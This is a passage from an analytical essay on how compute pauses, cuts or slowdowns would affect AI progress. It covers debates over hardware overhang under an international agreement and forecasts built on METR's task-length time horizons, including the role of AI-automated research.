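AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* describes the same two possibilities for a pause in larger training runs, and says the outcome would probably fall somewhere between them. Developers learn from each run how to do the next, so a run of 10²⁸ FLOP should go better after one of 10²⁷. AI products also bring in money and talent for later research. Both effects make a full catch-up less likely, and the second row of the table doesn't include them.

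Davidson applied this concern to Plan A in Forethought's July 2026 critique. If the agreement collapsed in 2033, the chips added by then would make the intelligence explosion 25 times faster than one before the agreement, so progress that would have taken a year would take about two weeks. With Kokotajlo's lower estimate, it would take about 40 days.

Unused algorithms would further speed up progress. Under Plan A, companies could keep researching new methods, but they would have to publish them, and an international body would ban those it judged too dangerous to use. A country that broke the agreement could adopt all the banned methods at once. More countries and companies would also have enough chips to try.

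The most extreme of these speeds are doubtful because some steps take a fixed amount of time however many chips a developer has. If an experiment needs a week to show a result, researchers cannot learn from it any sooner. To fit a year of progress into a day, they would have to find a way round every such wait almost immediately. This makes Davidson's figure for a collapse in 2040, about 600 times faster, much less believable than the 25-fold figure for 2033. But even the 2033 figure would fit a year of progress into about two weeks, which would leave governments very little time to respond.

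The AI Futures Project accepts that spare compute could make takeoff very fast once an international agreement ended. Plan A addresses this risk by having each side threaten to destroy the other's data centres if the other cheats. The United States would keep nearly all its data centres in Mongolia and China would keep its own in Canada, and each side's chips would need regular permission from the other to keep running.

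Davidson doubts that this would work. Detecting a violation might take days, and much of the intelligence explosion could be over by then. The victim might also prefer to race, because it would lose its own data centres too if it carried out the threat. The group considers such measures less important for rules within the United States. It expects those rules to last only about a year before China catches up, so fewer spare chips would accumulate.

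Davidson would instead stop the construction of chip factories and data centres and let software improve slowly. This resembles the first row of the table, in which a two-year restriction leaves a lasting delay of 14 months. One drawback is that larger models that reason in readable text may be safer than smaller ones whose reasoning people cannot follow. Another is that better algorithms leak to secret projects more easily than chips do. Forethought leans towards starting this way mainly because governments could allow new data centres later if that turned out to be safer, but would be very reluctant to destroy ones they had already built.

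## Checking the estimate against task-length forecasts

The formula for N and the simulations with a median of about 6 both measure progress in effective compute, which nobody can observe directly. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker used a more concrete measure, the length of task that AI systems can complete. They estimated how much task length depends on compute by comparing how the two have grown.

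### METR's time horizon

METR gives AI models a set of tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the same tasks. The length of a task is the time a professional needs. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR then fits a curve for each model that shows how its success rate falls as tasks get longer. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, and its 80% horizon, where the curve crosses 80%, is shorter.

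The horizon measures task difficulty, and an AI usually finishes a task several times faster than a person would. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

These tasks are tidier than most real work. They are self-contained, a program can score them, and the professionals start with no background knowledge of the project. In a note on the measure's limits, METR (2026) adds that some work is worth automating only if AI succeeds at least 98% of the time.

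### From compute growth to horizon growth

Whitfill and colleagues assume that a model's horizon, H, depends only on its effective compute. Software efficiency, S, follows the same growth law as before, S′/S = R × S^(−β), where research effort, R, depends only on experiment compute.

If experiment compute grows steadily, so does software efficiency. Research effort grows at α times the rate of compute, and difficulty grows at β times the rate of S. Growth in S is steady when these two balance:

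growth of S = (α/β) × growth of compute.

The model also relies on two observed trends. OpenAI's R&D compute grew at a roughly constant exponential rate from 2018 to 2025, according to an estimate that the researchers built from its tax filings and Epoch AI's data. METR's 50% horizon doubled about every 7 months from 2019 to 2025. In this model, both rates can be constant only if each tenfold increase in effective compute always multiplies the horizon by the same factor:

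H = constant × (training compute × S)^γ.

Combining the two equations gives

growth of H = γ × (1 + α/β) × growth of compute,

as long as training and experiments keep their shares of the total. Halving compute growth therefore halves horizon growth. If compute grew 2 times a year instead of 4, which is half as many doublings, the horizon would double every 14 months instead of every 7.

### The test on Llama and Qwen models

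If the horizon follows this power law, models that use the same algorithms but different amounts of training compute should lie on a straight line in a plot of log horizon against log compute, and the slope should be the same for every model family. Whitfill and colleagues checked this with Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models. They ran the Llama models on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does, and inferred other horizons from benchmark scores.

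This gave 30 data points. The researchers let each combination of family and benchmark start at its own level but fitted one slope to all of them. That slope explained about 91% of the remaining variation (an R² of 0.906). The largest models fell a little below the line, perhaps because Meta trained small and large Llama models on the same text, which gave the large ones too little data for their size. To correct for this, they replaced each model's compute with the least compute that could have reached the same training error, and R² rose to 0.949.

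The slope, γ, is about 0.454, so ten times the training compute with the same algorithms makes the horizon 2.8 times longer. An earlier informal analysis, *10x more training compute = 5x greater task length (kind of)*, found a factor of about 5 with an R² of 0.73. But it compared models from different years, so its figure includes the effect of better algorithms.

Whitfill and colleagues do not consider their test decisive, because it covers only two families and the line still bends slightly at the top. It also checks only how the horizon depends on effective compute. The points would look the same if algorithms had improved for reasons unrelated to compute, so the claim that research slows along with compute growth still rests on theory.

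A single power law may also be too simple for METR's tasks. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AIs on 228 tasks and found that 30-minute tasks are barely harder for AI than 2-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

### Forecasts under OpenAI's projected spending

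To forecast the horizon, Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's own spending projections up to 2030 and assumed that compute would then keep growing at its 2029–2030 rate. On this path, compute grows at about its old rate until 2028 and more slowly afterwards.

AI would then complete one-month tasks with 50% reliability in 2033, instead of 2029 on the old trend, which makes the wait from the end of 2025 about twice as long. Reaching 80% reliability on these tasks would be delayed by 7 years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them happens after compute has slowed.

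Accounting for the bend in the test data would make the delays longer. When the researchers fitted a curve instead of a straight line, the delay for one-week tasks at 50% reliability rose from 2 to 7 years, because on the curve each further increase in the horizon takes more compute than the last.

### What the model implies for a stop or a cut

These forecasts assume that compute grows more slowly, not that it drops once and then grows at the normal rate. In this model too, if compute fell tenfold and then resumed its normal fourfold growth a year, progress would only be delayed by a fixed 20 months.

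The formula describes only long-run horizon growth, which falls to zero once compute stops growing. Under the growth law, software keeps improving with flat compute, but ever more slowly. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that software efficiency was growing by a factor of about 3.5 a year. If compute was growing by a factor of 4 a year and α is 0.4, this implies a β of 0.44. The table uses these values to show how many times longer the horizon becomes after compute growth stops.

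| Years after the stop | Old trend | Each new model gets the same training compute | Training accumulates (E′ = T × S) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3 | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| 2 | 11 | 2.2 | 3.6 |
| 5 | 410 | 4.0 | 8.6 |

If training accumulates from one model to the next, progress that would have taken three years at the old pace would take 16. The AI Futures Project's growth-stop exercise gave 12 years for a similar amount of progress, but it also allowed for hiring and automation, so the two approaches roughly agree. If each new model gets only the same fixed amount of training, the same progress would take 57 years.

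The slowdown from a lasting tenfold cut is harder to check this way because it depends on α and β separately, and the observed trends determine only their ratio, about 0.9. The next table applies the long-run formula for N to pairs of values with that ratio.

| α | β | Slowdown from a tenfold cut |
|---|---|---|
| 0.22 | 0.24 | 2.4 |
| 0.4 | 0.44 | 3.8 |
| 0.65 | 0.71 | 6.2 |
| 1 | 1.1 | 10 |

With α = 1, research effort is proportional to compute, so training and research both run at a tenth of their old speed and N is 10 for any value of β. Lower values of α are possible even if compute is the only input to research, since a laboratory can choose which experiments to drop. The task-length trend is therefore consistent with the simulated median slowdown of about 6, but it fits a slowdown of 3 or 9 equally well.

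### The faster trend in 2026

The horizon is now growing much faster than assumed in the model. METR's November report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months. At that rate the horizon grows 10-fold a year, compared with 3.3-fold when the doubling time was 7 months. The best public models reach 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks, which METR needed because its older set gives unreliable results above 16 hours.

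At this rate, public models would reach tasks one working month long (about 167 hours) around September 2027. That is about two years earlier than under the old trend and six years earlier than in the forecast with slower compute growth.

Growth in task length may not have been steady even from 2019 to 2025. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a doubling time of 196 days for the whole period, but 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. ryan_greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (August 2025), which was based on less data, gives about 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025.

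Errors in the human completion times probably don't explain the change. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with several treatments of uncertain times and failed human attempts, and the doubling time always moved by less than 10%. The horizons are less certain; counting failed attempts, for example, raises them by 28 to 47%. METR may also have given harder tasks to stronger professionals, which could affect the doubling time too, but the reanalysis could not test for this.

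The easy stretch that Fithian found could explain some of the earlier acceleration. GPT-4's horizon was under 4 minutes and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's was about an hour, so frontier models crossed that stretch between 2023 and early 2025. Their horizons are now far beyond it and still growing fast.

Compute growth alone cannot explain the new rate either. Under the proportional rule, a doubling time of 3.6 months would require compute to grow about 15-fold a year instead of 4-fold. OpenAI's and Anthropic's spending on compute is growing only 3- or 4-fold a year. According to Bot Mutiny, METR is confident that Anthropic's acceleration did not come from faster growth in training compute.

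Another possible cause is a change in how developers use their compute. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis from early 2026, also estimated growth at about 10 times a year, but predicted it would slow in 2026 or 2027 once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of compute. METR's November figure shows no slowdown yet.

Time horizons may be growing more slowly on real work than on benchmark tasks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares horizons extrapolated from METR's data with figures that OpenAI and Google published on their own internal work. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. If the gap stayed at 33 times, real work would be about 18 months behind the benchmark at the current pace. But Naam finds that the gap is widening, so some of the acceleration may be limited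 to tidy tasks that a program can score.

### Adding AI researchers to the model

METR's guess that AI caused about 80% of Anthropic's current acceleration is a more serious problem for a model without research labour. Cotra estimates that, if labour and experiment compute matter equally, AI would have to multiply researchers' output 4 to 9 times to double the overall pace of progress. Keeping up that pace as ideas get harder to find might take a factor of about 10, and Anthropic's staff informally report a factor of about 12.

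Whitfill and colleagues consider labour in an appendix. If the number of staff grows 1.6 times a year, as OpenAI's did, halving compute growth reduces horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. Labour makes little difference because the number of human staff grows so slowly. By the same calculation, ending compute growth would remove about 90% of horizon growth.

The result changes if AI makes research labour grow much faster. Suppose compute still grows 4-fold a year and faster labour growth alone cut the doubling time from 7 months to 3.6. By the appendix's formula, research labour would have to grow about 37-fold a year. If Anthropic's staff gained their full 12-fold boost within one year and the company also hired at OpenAI's rate, its research labour would have grown 19-fold. That is well short of 37-fold, but close enough to make AI a plausible cause of much of the acceleration. If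 labour grew 37-fold every year, ending compute growth would remove only about 44% of horizon growth.

That figure probably understates the loss, because AI researchers also need compute. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that a roughly twofold speed-up from labour alone rules out the strongest bottleneck views, in which research can go no faster than its compute allows. Davidson still thinks compute could become a bottleneck later. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

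AI systems that do research thus make progress depend less on the growth of compute and more on its level. As models improve, the same chips can do more research each month, so progress can speed up even if compute stays flat. But a tenfold cut in compute would slow progress more than it would have before. If automation raised α from 0.4 to 0.65 while β stayed at 0.44, the slowdown would rise from 3.8 to 5.7.
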